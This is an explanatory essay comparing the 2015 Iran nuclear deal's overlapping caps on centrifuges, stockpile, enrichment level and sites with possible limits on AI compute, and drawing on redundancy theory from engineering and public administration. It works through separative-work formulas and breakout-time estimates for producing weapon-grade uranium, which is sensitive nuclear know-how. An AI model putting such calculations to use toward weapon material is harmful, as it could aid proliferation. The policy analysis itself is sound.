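# Overlapping limits in arms agreements: the 2015 Iran nuclear deal and caps on AI compute

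## The 2015 Iran limits and the units they counted

Iran and six powers (China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) in Vienna on 14 July 2015. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and close inspection of it, and in return the United Nations, the European Union and the United States agreed to lift the sanctions they had imposed over the programme. Six days later, the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 2231* (2015), which includes the agreement's full text as an annex.

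Most of the limits concerned uranium. The negotiators capped the number of machines that could enrich it, the weight of enriched uranium that Iran could keep, the level to which Iran could enrich, and the places where it could do so. Each of these is a unit of account, meaning a quantity that an agreement counts and caps. One reason to cap several is that if Iran cheated on one, or inspectors measured it wrongly, the others might still slow a rush to a bomb. People who want to limit the development of powerful AI systems now also have to choose whether to cap one quantity or several. They can count chips, the chips that work together in one installation, or the computation that goes into a model.

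### Enrichment and separative work

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different weights. About 0.7 percent is the lighter isotope, uranium-235, and about 99.3 percent is uranium-238, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants around the world. Uranium-235 sustains the chain reaction in a bomb or an ordinary reactor, and enrichment raises its share. Most nuclear power plants use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent, known as weapon-grade. The IAEA sets the line between low-enriched and high-enriched uranium at 20 percent.

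Enrichment works on a gas, so plants first turn mined uranium oxide into uranium hexafluoride (UF6), according to the World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*. The gas goes into a centrifuge, whose rotor spins fast enough to push the slightly heavier molecules outwards. *The Iran War*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes how slightly enriched gas leaves near the axis and passes to the next machine, while slightly depleted gas leaves near the wall and returns to the previous one. The two isotopes differ so little in mass that one machine barely separates them, so operators link centrifuges into long chains called cascades. Cascades at Natanz, Iran's main plant, held 164 or 174 machines each. Nearly all were first-generation IR-1s, which were inefficient and prone to crashing.

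The standard measure of the effort involved is the separative work unit (SWU). Eurostat's *Separative work unit (SWU)* (2021) equates one SWU with one kilogram of separative work, which can mislead, because the kilogram is not a kilogram of uranium. It comes out of a formula. Suppose a plant takes in a mass F of feed and turns it into a mass P of product and a mass T of depleted waste, or tails. Write x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each of these streams. Then

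V(x) = (2x − 1) · ln[x / (1 − x)]

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

The function V has no units, so separative work has units of mass. To make one kilogram of 90 percent uranium from natural uranium, with 0.3 percent uranium-235 left in the tails, a plant needs about 218 kg of feed and 193 SWU.

Most of the separative work in enriching uranium from 0.7 to 90 percent is done at the low levels, where most of the unwanted uranium-238 is removed. The 218 kg of natural uranium shrinks to about 27 kg by 3.67 percent, the level that the JCPOA allowed, and to less than 5 kg by 20 percent. With the same tails, the formula shows that reaching 3.67 percent takes about 64 percent of the total work, reaching 5 percent takes 71 percent and reaching 20 percent takes 90 percent. NTI's *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, gives 70 percent for the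 5 percent level. The exact shares depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the tails, but the pattern does not.

Reactor-grade uranium has already undergone much of the enrichment work needed to make weapons-grade uranium, so a cap on centrifuges was not enough by itself. Centrifuges determine how fast a state can enrich uranium, but a state with few centrifuges and a large stockpile would start with most of the work done.

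### What the agreement capped

The figures below come from Annex I of the agreement. The durations run from Implementation Day, 16 January 2016, when the IAEA confirmed Iran's initial cuts and the other parties lifted sanctions.

| Limit | Unit of account | Cap | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | IR-1 machines at Natanz | 5,060, in no more than 30 cascades | 10 years |
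| Centrifuges installed | IR-1 machines at Natanz and Fordow | 6,104 (5,060 at Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow) | 10 years at Natanz, 15 years at Fordow |
| Stockpile | Kilograms of UF6, or the equivalent in other chemical forms | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Enrichment level | Percentage of uranium-235 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Sites | Location | Natanz only, with no nuclear material at Fordow | 15 years |

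Fordow was Iran's second enrichment plant, built underground. The deal barred Iran from using the 1,044 centrifuges left there on uranium. Some were to make stable isotopes for medicine and industry, and the rest were to stand idle.

These were deep cuts. Before the deal, Iran had about 19,000 installed centrifuges and about 10,000 kg of low-enriched uranium, according to the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*, a summary of the April 2015 Lausanne framework. The number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell by less, from about 10,200 to 5,060, according to *Understanding the JCPOA*, a guide from the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the agreement. Iran had to store the surplus centrifuges under IAEA monitoring, along with the pipework needed to reconnect them quickly, and could draw on the store only to replace broken machines one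 for one.

Each unit needed rules about what it included. The 300 kg stockpile limit was a weight of UF6 gas, about a third of which is fluorine, so it allowed only about 203 kg of uranium. The Arms Control Association estimated that the full allowance, if enriched further, would supply about a quarter of the material needed for one bomb. The cap also covered other chemical forms, since Iran could otherwise have met it by converting gas to powder and later converting the powder back. Iran had to dilute anything above 300 kg to the natural level or send it abroad in exchange for natural uranium. The cap excluded Russian-made fuel assemblies for Russian-supplied reactors and other finished fuel that met agreed standards, on the reasoning that converting such fuel back to UF6 is slow and difficult and that inspectors would notice.

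A cap of 5,060 centrifuges limits enrichment only if the centrifuges do not improve, and Iran already had 1,008 of a stronger type, the IR-2m, installed at Natanz. According to *Uranium*, a chapter in a Belfer Center guide to the agreement, specialists expected the IR-2m to do three to five times the work of an IR-1. The agreement sent those machines into storage. It allowed research on a few more advanced types only in ways that did not accumulate enriched uranium, and it required Iran and the IAEA to agree on a procedure for measuring how well the main types performed. *Uranium* interprets the last requirement as protecting the unit that the cap counted, since a markedly improved IR-1 would have taken Iran over the cap without adding machines.

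In years 11 to 13, according to the Arms Control Association, Iran could bring in advanced centrifuges but had to retire an equal amount of capacity in IR-1s. If an IR-6 did the work of seven IR-1s, Iran would have to retire seven IR-1s for each IR-6 it started up. The unit would then have been enrichment capacity, measured in IR-1s. Inspectors can count machines more easily than they can measure capacity, but capacity is closer to what the other parties cared about.

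### Breakout and sneak-out

To judge the limits together, the American government converted them into breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Jeffrey Lewis, a nonproliferation scholar, specifies in *Visualizing Centrifuge Limits Under the Iran Deal* that the state would produce the uranium at its declared facilities, which inspectors already know about.

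"Enough for one bomb" conventionally means one significant quantity, which for high-enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235. *Uranium* gives this as about 28 kg of metal at 90 percent enrichment, or about 40 kg of UF6. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded, allowing for losses in manufacture. People often take it for the minimum a bomb needs, and George Moore objects to that reading in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (2025). He points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium where the IAEA uses 8, and that a lower figure would force the agency to inspect more often, which its member states would have to pay for. So a breakout time is better for comparing sets of limits than for predicting when a particular state would have its first weapon.

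In April 2015, the White House put Iran's breakout time at two to three months and said the deal aimed to extend it to at least one year, for at least ten years. The starting estimate was for a programme already frozen by an interim agreement of November 2013; for the period just before that freeze, *Uranium* gives one to two months. It assumed that Iran would use every centrifuge installed at both plants and its stock of low-enriched uranium.

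The one-year figure assumed that the IR-1 would perform as observed, several times below its theoretical capacity, and that the cascades at Natanz would keep their existing arrangement, which was poorly suited to making high-enriched uranium. Some experts outside government argued that Iran could cut the year by a few months or more by running the machines better, rearranging the cascades, keeping more than 300 kg or reinstalling centrifuges from storage. Together, these steps would breach several of the limits, and the outcome depends on how many of them fail at once. The Arms Control Association expected breakout time to stay above twelve months through year 13, because capacity would not grow, whereas *Uranium* has it shortening gradually from year 11. Its contributors differed on year 15, some expecting a return to two or three months and others a few weeks, although the stockpile and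 enrichment caps would still have been in force to slow the decline.

None of these estimates includes the time needed to make a weapon. After producing the gas, Iran would have had to convert it to metal, shape the metal into a core, assemble the other components and fit the device to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* estimates that this would take several months or longer and says it would be easier to hide than enrichment. It also argues that a state would be unlikely to leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for a single untested bomb, and that building several would take more material and therefore more time.

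Breakout also doesn't cover sneak-out, the route that American intelligence agencies thought more likely, in which a state makes bomb material at secret sites instead of declared ones. Inspectors could visit Natanz every day, so a state that wanted a bomb would have good reason to make the material elsewhere. The caps on declared centrifuges and stocks do little directly against a hidden plant, so the agreement addressed that danger by monitoring the supply chain. For 20 years, surveillance of centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, and of the equipment that makes them, would have let inspectors check that Iran was not building machines for a hidden plant. For 25 years, monitoring of all uranium ore concentrate would have meant that such a plant also needed a secret source of uranium.

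President Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018, and Iran began to breach the limits in 2019. The United Nations reimposed its sanctions in 2025. *Main provisions of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal abandoned by Trump*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times in June 2026, described the agreement as effectively dead.

### The units for AI compute

Limits on AI also need units, and the usual ones describe computation. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip or group of chips performs these operations, and is roughly analogous to SWU per year for a centrifuge. An H100-equivalent expresses that speed as a number of NVIDIA H100s, a data-centre chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. A chip twice as fast counts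 as two, though the ratio depends on the numerical precision used for the comparison. A cluster is a set of chips with connections fast enough for them to work on one task together, and a cluster limit is a cap, or a registration threshold, on a cluster's capacity. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, so it is a quantity of work, like SWU. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at full speed for 100 days would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Twice as many chips would take half the time, and a real run would take longer in either case because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

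## When a second limit protects against the failure of the first

The JCPOA capped several quantities at once. Whether that made it safer than a deal with one cap depends on what each cap would contribute if another failed. A cap can contribute in four ways, which are easier to tell apart in an imaginary fishery than in a centrifuge plant. Suppose a government wants to hold the yearly catch in a bay to 1,000 tonnes, and each boat can catch up to two tonnes a day.

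### Four roles for a limit

Limits are redundant when any one of them would give enough protection if the others failed. For example, a government could cap the fish that boats land at 1,000 tonnes and the time they spend fishing at 500 boat-days a year. If the harbour scales read low, the boats still run out of days after catching about 1,000 tonnes. If skippers falsify their logbooks and fish for longer, the cap on landings still limits them to 1,000 tonnes.

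Complementary limits give the intended protection only when all of them hold. The government could instead license ten boats and open the bay for 50 days. If each boat catches two tonnes a day, the total catch is 1,000 tonnes. If five unlicensed boats join them, the catch rises to 1,500 tonnes, even though the season still lasts 50 days.

A backstop is a cruder second limit that normally has no effect but applies when the main measure is wrong. Suppose the government relies on the scales, and every lorry leaving the harbour carries 20 tonnes. It could add a rule that closes the bay after the 60th lorry. In an ordinary year only 50 lorries leave, so the rule does nothing. If the scales read low, the rule caps the total at 1,200 tonnes, which is more than the government wanted but much better than having no ceiling.

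A cross-check compares two measured quantities that must agree, so an error in either one shows up as a mismatch. For example, a government could compare the weight of fish that crews land with the weight that merchants buy. This comparison doesn't limit the catch, but if crews report 1,000 tonnes and merchants report 1,150, somebody has made a mistake or lied, and inspectors know to investigate.

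Nuclear material accounting relies on the same idea. Inspectors take the uranium a plant held at the start of a period, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what they find at the end. The IAEA calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Suppose an enrichment plant takes in 1,000 kg of natural uranium, enriches it to 3.67 percent and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails. It should end up with about 122 kg of product and 878 kg of tails. If inspectors find all of the tails but only 100 kg of product, then 22 kg is missing, and either somebody weighed something wrongly or somebody took it. Measurements are imperfect, so the difference is rarely zero, and inspectors have to decide how large a gap to investigate.

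When two measurements disagree, a third can help show which is wrong. In *When Failure is an Option*, a study of aviation, John Downer (2009) traces the modern engineering idea of redundancy to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who was trying to build a dependable computer out of thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. Von Neumann proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer that most of them gave.

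Whether a limit is necessary or only a backup depends partly on the aim. If only 15 boats work on that coast and the government would tolerate a catch of 1,500 tonnes, the 50-day season is enough by itself and the licences are a backup. Likewise, the caps on Iran's centrifuges and stockpile were redundant or complementary depending on how much breakout time the other parties wanted to keep.

### The argument for adding limits

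The case for several limits rests on four premises:

1. Any limit may fail, because a state cheats or because inspectors measure wrongly.
2. The failures are largely independent, so whatever defeats one limit usually leaves the others standing.
3. The limits that remain are enough to give the protection that the parties want.
4. Adding a limit does not weaken the others.

If all four are true, an extra limit makes the agreement safer. Whether limits fail and whether the remaining ones are enough depend on the particular agreement. For the Iran deal, Iran's record and the calculations of its breakout time provide evidence on both. Independence and side effects are more general questions. Engineers and political scientists have argued about them for decades, mostly in the context of aircraft, government agencies and security guards, and much of that work also applies to agreements.

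Whether limits are enough also depends on the threat they must stop. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, the nuclear security specialist Matthew Bunn (2004) notes that a guard force that would almost certainly beat three well-armed attackers may have little chance against ten. Regulators therefore first specify the attack that a plant must be able to defeat, then judge its defences against that attack. The JCPOA's equivalent standard was the one-year breakout time, which did not cover sneak-out.

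### The arithmetic

Redundancy is attractive because the chance that every safeguard fails shrinks quickly as independent safeguards are added. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, an article on a website about decision-making, quotes an example from the political scientist Jonathan Bendor. A car has two brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each fails one time in ten, and neither affects the other, both fail one time in a hundred. A third circuit cuts that to one in a thousand. Three redundant limits that failed independently at the same rate would also all fail together one time in a thousand.

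If the three limits are complementary, the protection survives only when all of them hold. The probability of that is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent, so the chance of losing the protection is about 27 percent. For two such parts with failure rates x and y, McCormack's *Rechtin on Ultraquality* gives the combined failure rate as x + y − xy, which is nearly the sum of the two when both are small. Long chains are much more likely to fail. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post on military procurement, calculates that a process of 100 steps, each with a 99 percent chance of success, succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time.

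In an intermediate case, any two of three limits are enough, so the agreement fails only when at least two of them fail. If each limit has a 10 percent chance of failing, independently of the others, this happens about 2.8 percent of the time.

All of these figures assume that failures are independent. Engineers have several ways of relaxing the assumption, and the simplest is the beta-factor model. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes it in a handbook for assessing risk at power plants. The model splits the failures of each component into two kinds. A fraction β comes from causes that knock out every component in the group at once, and the rest happen separately. If each of n redundant limits fails with probability Q, then

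P(all fail) ≈ [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ + βQ

If Q is 10 percent and β is a tenth, each limit has a 9 percent chance of failing on its own and a 1 percent chance of failing along with the others. The chance that three limits all fail is then 0.09³ + 0.01, or about 1.1 percent, which is roughly eleven times what it would be if failures were independent.

| Number of limits | One is enough, failures independent | One is enough, a tenth of failures shared | All must hold, failures independent |
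|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 27% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 34% |

Nobody has measured how often limits in arms agreements fail, or what share of the failures have a common cause, so these inputs are only illustrations and the pattern matters more than the exact figures. When some failures have a shared cause, the second limit provides most of the benefit of adding limits and the fourth provides almost none, because no number of limits can bring the risk below the 1 percent chance of a shared failure. With three limits in place, halving the share of failures with a common cause would reduce the risk from 1.1 to about 0.6 percent, far more than adding a fourth limit would.

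With complementary limits, by contrast, the protection is lost if any one fails, so an event that breaks all three does no more damage than an event that breaks one. If a tenth of the failures are shared, the 27 percent falls slightly, to about 25.

The NRC handbook notes that the beta-factor model omits events that disable some components but not others, and that American plant operators have mostly replaced it with more detailed versions. The handbook still recommends the model as an option where information on common-cause failures is scarce, as it is for arms agreements.

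Any of these formulas has a bigger problem when applied to agreements, because scales drift by accident but a state that cheats chooses which limit to break. Bunn points out that protecting a site against intelligent people is harder than protecting it against natural hazards and human error, because attackers may think of something the designers did not. A cheating state needs to defeat only the easiest of several complementary limits, but it has to defeat every redundant one, and each breach gives inspectors another chance to notice. If inspectors had an even chance of catching each of three breaches, and the chances were independent, they would catch at least one 87.5 percent of the time. Deliberate cheating therefore makes it much more important to know whether limits are redundant or complementary, and it makes a figure like 10 percent hard to interpret.

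### One event that defeats several limits

A common-cause failure is one event that defeats several safeguards at once. For nuclear plants, the IAEA defines it as multiple component failures from shared root causes. Such failures can surprise people who have estimated risk by multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities, and Downer collects several examples from aerospace. In June 1982, a British Airways Boeing 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, although a 747 can fly relatively safely on one. The crew restarted them after the aircraft dropped out of the cloud. Until then, the industry had considered such a failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault.

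Identical parts are especially likely to fail together. In 1996 the guidance computer of the Ariane 5 rocket and its identical backup shut down within milliseconds of each other because both had produced a number too large for them to handle. The rocket broke up within a minute of launch.

Sometimes one failure causes the next. When the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded in July 1989, the two wing engines still gave plenty of thrust, but shrapnel cut all three hydraulic systems the pilots needed to steer. *Redundancy Killers* (1998), an engineering paper, separates cascades like this from cases where an outside event, such as the ash cloud, strikes several parts at once. Both invalidate the simple calculation. Designers can put barriers between the parts to help prevent cascades, but to guard against an outside event they need parts that respond to it in different ways.

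Using different kinds of parts helps only to the extent that the parts differ. The NRC handbook describes a 1998 event at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in which the packing failed together in pumps driven by electric motors and pumps driven by steam turbines. The two kinds of pump had a similar component. Under American standards, analysts should look for such links in operating conditions, environment, design or manufacturer, and maintenance. In a separate report on assessing faults at plants, the NRC says that a greater potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of a fault's seriousness.

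Limits in different units have some of this diversity. A faulty scale will make inspectors misjudge a stockpile, but it won't affect their count of centrifuges. The limits can still fail for the same reasons, though. The same inspectors may check all of them, working from the same declarations, and the same government has to let the inspectors in. If a state withdraws from an agreement, all the limits on it end at once, and caps on declared equipment don't cover a secret plant. Limits on AI compute could also fail together, for instance if the chip count, the cluster limit and the estimate of training compute were all based on the same sales records.

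A backstop is normally slack, so it can stop working without anybody noticing. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737's rudder control, which had a main slide and a reserve slide. In 1995, the US Federal Aviation Administration objected that the reserve slide could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one fault away from disaster for long periods. The same could happen to the rule about lorries, because if nobody counts them in ordinary years, nobody will know whether the counting works in a year when the scales are wrong.

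A layered system also needs a mechanism to decide when a part has failed, and McCormack points out that this mechanism can be the weakest link. Two redundant units that each fail 1 percent of the time fail together 0.01 percent of the time, but if the mechanism that chooses between them also fails 1 percent of the time, the system is slightly worse than a single unit. In an arms agreement, the parties or a body they appoint must decide whether somebody has broken a limit. If they are deadlocked, the number of limits makes little difference.

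### Landau's defence of overlap

Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, made the classic case for duplication in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He began with an emergency landing he had experienced on a plane with a faulty rudder. The pilot told him afterwards that he had steered by compensating with other features of the plane. Landau explained that an airliner is "a very redundant system". The plane had no spare rudder, but its other controls could do some of the same work.

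According to Acquisition Talk, which quotes the essay at length, Landau was arguing against the belief that an ideal organisation has no duplication. If no unit does another's job, every unit has to be perfectly reliable. Landau cited von Neumann's result that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Each equal addition of parts cuts the chance of failure by the same factor, so a modest amount of duplication can make a system much more reliable. The blog adds that overlapping projects expose one another's errors. It argues that nobody would have known how much the Pentagon was overpaying for launches if SpaceX had not built a competing rocket. In the terms used for limits, the second project is a cross-check as well as a spare.

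Landau stuck to the argument in a later paper with Chisholm, *The Arrogance of Optimism*, where they called efficiency the most pernicious doctrine ever imposed on public administration.

The obvious objection to overlap is cost. Michael Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* cites a 2011 government audit that counted more than 100 US federal programmes for surface transport and 82 for teacher quality. Most academics, he writes, want less duplication, because overlapping programmes are expensive to coordinate and can undermine one another when coordination is poor. Some legal scholars defend it where the stakes are high. They argue, for example, that food stamps and tax credits for low earners should succeed or fail independently. Doran's own explanation is that American duplication mostly comes from congressional committees protecting their territory. If so, overlap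 is no more likely to be found where failure would be worst than anywhere else. An agreement could end up with the same kind of overlap if each negotiating government insisted on its own cap.

Landau was arguing about reliability and did not claim that every duplicate was worth its price, so his defenders have a fair answer to the complaint about cost. A reader of the Acquisition Talk post pointed out that Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary whose budgeting system the blog blames for eliminating duplication, also gave the country the nuclear triad of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles. His analysts paid for this expensive redundancy because they thought failure would be catastrophic.

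A harder objection is that Landau borrowed his arithmetic from machines, but government agencies know about each other. The political scientist Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) notes that earlier work treated what agencies do as given. In Ting's model, agencies choose their own policies and how hard they work, and their aims can conflict with those of the politician who assigns the task. A second agency may then change what the first one does, so we cannot simply multiply their failure rates. The best-known criticism of redundancy in nuclear security starts from this point.

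### Sagan's objections

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear plants. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could make the plants less secure. His three reasons all challenge the premise that adding a safeguard does not weaken the others.

One is common-mode error, another name for common-cause failure. Unlike in the ash cloud example, the added part is itself the source of the danger. Farnam Street reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines, in which 40 percent of engine failures are of a kind, such as a fire, that destroys the other engines too. If each engine fails 10 percent of the time, an aircraft is lost 10 percent of the time with one engine, 8.2 percent with two and 11.5 percent with three. The real failure rates are tiny, but Boeing used the same kind of analysis when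 it gave the 777 two engines instead of three or more. A surplus limit is merely useless in the beta-factor model, but a surplus engine in Sagan's example does harm because it adds its own chance of a fire.

With guards, the equivalent of a fire is an insider who helps the attackers, and each new recruit might be one. Bunn replies that one traitor matters less in a larger force. If five guards face three attackers and one guard changes sides, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among 20 should make little difference. A larger force can also require that nobody perform a critical task alone. This reply is good when the extra guards give the force a comfortable margin, but it does not help if one insider can disable the alarm for everybody.

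An extra limit can create danger in a similar way. Suppose each limit produces a false accusation one year in twenty, because of a bad measurement or an ambiguous rule. With three limits, the parties would face at least one false accusation in about one year in seven. If any accusation could lead a party to leave the agreement, a dispute over a minor limit could end the important limits too. Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the American missile-warning network nearly triggered nuclear wars. Agreeing in advance on small penalties for small breaches would reduce the danger by keeping a dispute over one limit from spreading to the rest.

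Sagan's next reason is that people may shirk when they know others are doing the same job. In his model, a lone guard has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard lowers every guard's chance by 15 percentage points. If guards act separately and each has a chance e of stopping an attack, n guards stop it with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. That probability peaks at about 84 percent with two guards and falls to zero with six, when each guard is useless. Bunn shows that this result depends heavily on subtracting a fixed amount. If each additional guard instead multiplies everyone's chance by 0.85, the combined probability peaks at about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. With a multiplier of 0.95, it climbs to nearly 100 percent and stays there for any plausible number of guards. Bunn says no public data exist to choose between these models, but he finds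 the multiplying versions more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't believe that guards become useless after the first few.

The engineer George Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, gives the more basic reply that redundancy has little relevance to nuclear security. As a later paper summarises his argument, guards are not redundant parts because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. Stopping ten attackers takes a group of guards, which makes the guards closer to complementary limits than redundant ones. On this view, Sagan has shown that guards work poorly as backups, which is little help in judging whether a plant has enough of them.

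The people who enforce limits on centrifuges can shirk. A government that trusts the stockpile cap, for example, may put less effort into counting centrifuges. Inspectors may also have too much to do. Bunn lists ways a rushed expansion can weaken a guard force, including longer hours for existing guards and weaker background checks on new ones, and reports some evidence that American plants had experienced both after 2001. An agreement could have a similar problem if it added a limit without adding inspectors to check it.

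Sagan's last reason is overcompensation, in which people who feel safer take more risks. He applied it to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after cold weather stiffened both of the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had listed the second ring as a backup. In Sagan's account, which Farnam Street quotes, four senior managers at the company that made the boosters first supported a delay because of the cold, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. Sagan's reading is contested. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that the managers were following established rules for judging risk, and the commission that investigated the accident emphasised pressure to launch on schedule.

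Navid Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a simulation of a site that hires guards whenever people feel insecure. Common-mode error made the policy backfire. Security rose at first, then fell as more infiltrators got in, and the managers responded by hiring more guards. Shirking made the force less efficient and worsened the damage from infiltrators. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire, but it left the site in a state where common-mode error easily could, which resembles the Challenger case. These results show that Sagan's mechanisms are coherent and how they might interact, but not how strong they are in real organisations, because Ghaffarzadegan built the model mostly from Sagan's hypotheses and had little data to check it against. The simulation also held managers' capacity to supervise guards constant, and the backfire came from hiring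 guards faster than managers could supervise them. That suggests increasing supervision along with the guards or, in an agreement, inspection along with the limits.

Overcompensation is probably the most serious of the three objections for people negotiating limits, because negotiators trade one thing for another. Suppose the fishing fleet asks for 800 boat-days instead of 500, and the government agrees because the scales will detect any excess. The boats can now catch 1,600 tonnes within their allowance of days, so if the scales fail, the bay is overfished. Both sides can still say the agreement contains two limits, but only the scales now hold the catch to 1,000 tonnes. To keep the limits redundant, the government would have to set each one as if the other did not exist, and the fleet would have less reason to sign.

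## How much breakout time survives if one Iran limit fails

We can test whether the caps on Iran's centrifuges and uranium were redundant or complementary by removing one cap, keeping the others, and calculating how long Iran would have needed to make enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. If that time is still longer than the warning time the other parties wanted, the remaining caps were enough on their own.

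### From separative work to months

The calculation starts with the value function V, the part of the SWU formula that depends on the concentration x. To be useful, a measure of a centrifuge's output should not change with the material passing through the machine. Glaser (2008) shows in *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* that this requires the second derivative of V to be 1/[x(1 − x)]², which is true of the formula given earlier.

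Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of product at concentration p from feed at concentration f, and leaves tails at concentration t. It needs φ kilograms of feed and S units of separative work:

φ = (p − t) / (f − t)

S = V(p) + (φ − 1) · V(t) − φ · V(f)

With natural uranium as feed, 90 percent product and 0.4 percent tails, φ is about 288 and S about 170. S falls to about 63 with 3.67 percent feed and about 18 with 19.75 percent feed. The physicist Richard Garwin got the same results in a spreadsheet that the Washington Institute, an American think tank, has described. One bomb takes 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent, so making that much from natural uranium takes about 4,740 SWU.

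Breakout time is the work still to be done divided by the speed of the plant:

T = (W − B) / R

W is the enrichment work needed for one bomb, B is the work already done on the stockpile, and R is the enrichment rate in separative work units (SWU) per year. Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020) compares the inputs to sliders that lengthen or shorten breakout time as they move.

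R is the number of machines multiplied by the work each can do in a year. B depends on both the weight of the stockpile and its enrichment level. A kilogram of uranium holds about 3.9 SWU at 3.67 percent and about 33 at 20 percent. The 300 kg of UF6 that the JCPOA allowed contains 203 kg of uranium, which would hold about 790 SWU at the permitted level. At 20 percent it would hold about 6,800, more than a whole bomb requires. Limiting the banked work therefore takes a cap on weight and a cap on enrichment level together. B also has a ceiling, because material that would not go into the bomb saves no work on it.

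The site limit does not appear in the formula, since a centrifuge does the same work at Fordow as at Natanz. The limit matters because it affects whether inspectors see the work and whether anybody could stop it.

### Removing the caps one at a time

At 0.9 SWU per machine per year, 5,060 IR-1s produce about 4,550 SWU annually. Starting with the permitted 300 kg stockpile, Iran would have needed about 3,950 more SWU, which takes 10.4 months. With no enriched uranium, it would have needed 12.5 months, so the allowance shortened the other parties' warning by about two months.

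The table uses the same idealised arithmetic to calculate breakout time when a limit fails. It assumes that every centrifuge runs continuously and that operators can rearrange the plant instantly, so the times are not predictions. The large stockpile is 10,000 kg of UF6 enriched to 3.67 percent. The table treats all 19,000 centrifuges as IR-1s, although about 1,000 of those Iran had installed before the deal were more powerful.

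| Case | Work left (SWU) | Rate (SWU a year) | Time to one bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| All limits hold | 3,950 | 4,550 | about 10 months |
| Only the stockpile cap fails (10,000 kg) | 980 | 4,550 | about 2.5 months |
| Only the machine cap fails (19,000 IR-1s) | 3,950 | 17,100 | about 3 months |
| Stockpile and machine caps both fail | 980 | 17,100 | about 3 weeks |
| Only the level cap fails (300 kg at 20 percent) | 340 | 4,550 | under a month, after about 10 months making the material |
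| All caps hold, but IR-1s are 25 percent better than assumed | 3,950 | 5,690 | about 8 months |
| All caps hold at Natanz, and a secret plant adds 1,000 IR-1s | 3,950 | 5,450 | about 9 months |
| Secret plant alone, natural uranium | 4,740 | 900 | about 5 years |
| Secret plant alone, with a diverted large stockpile | 980 | 900 | about 13 months |

When enriched feed is plentiful, breakout time depends on how much uranium-235 the plant leaves in the waste, or tails. With 0.4 percent tails, Natanz would need about 1,760 SWU and 4.6 months. A state in a hurry would leave more uranium-235 behind. With 2 percent tails, the plant would need only 980 SWU but twice as much feed, about 2,200 kg of UF6. The table uses the 980 SWU figure in these cases. Where natural uranium provides most of the feed, the table assumes 0.4 percent tails. Assuming 0.3 or 0.5 percent instead would change the 10.4-month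 estimate to 11.6 or 9.5 months.

The stockpile and machine caps look equally important in the table, but they would fail at different speeds. Natanz would need about three weeks to produce 100 kg of UF6 at 3.67 percent, and that extra 100 kg would cut breakout time by about three weeks. So if Iran kept its output instead of diluting it or shipping it out, the other parties would lose about a week of warning for each week of delay, until the stock reached roughly 1,100 kg. Iran would need a little over a year to get the full effect of a large stockpile. At the same pace, it would need more than five years to reach 10,000 kg, so a sudden jump to that amount would require a hidden stock or a huge accounting error.

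The stockpile cap would fail slowly, but Iran could easily erode it. FPRI (2015), a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay written before the deal was complete, criticises such a cap because it works only if Iran keeps giving up material it already has. Iran could blame an excess on a broken conversion plant or a late shipment, and the stock would be far over the limit by the time anybody was sure that a breakout was under way. With a low cap on centrifuges, the essay argues, Iran would have to install more of them to shorten its breakout time, which would be hard to explain as an accident.

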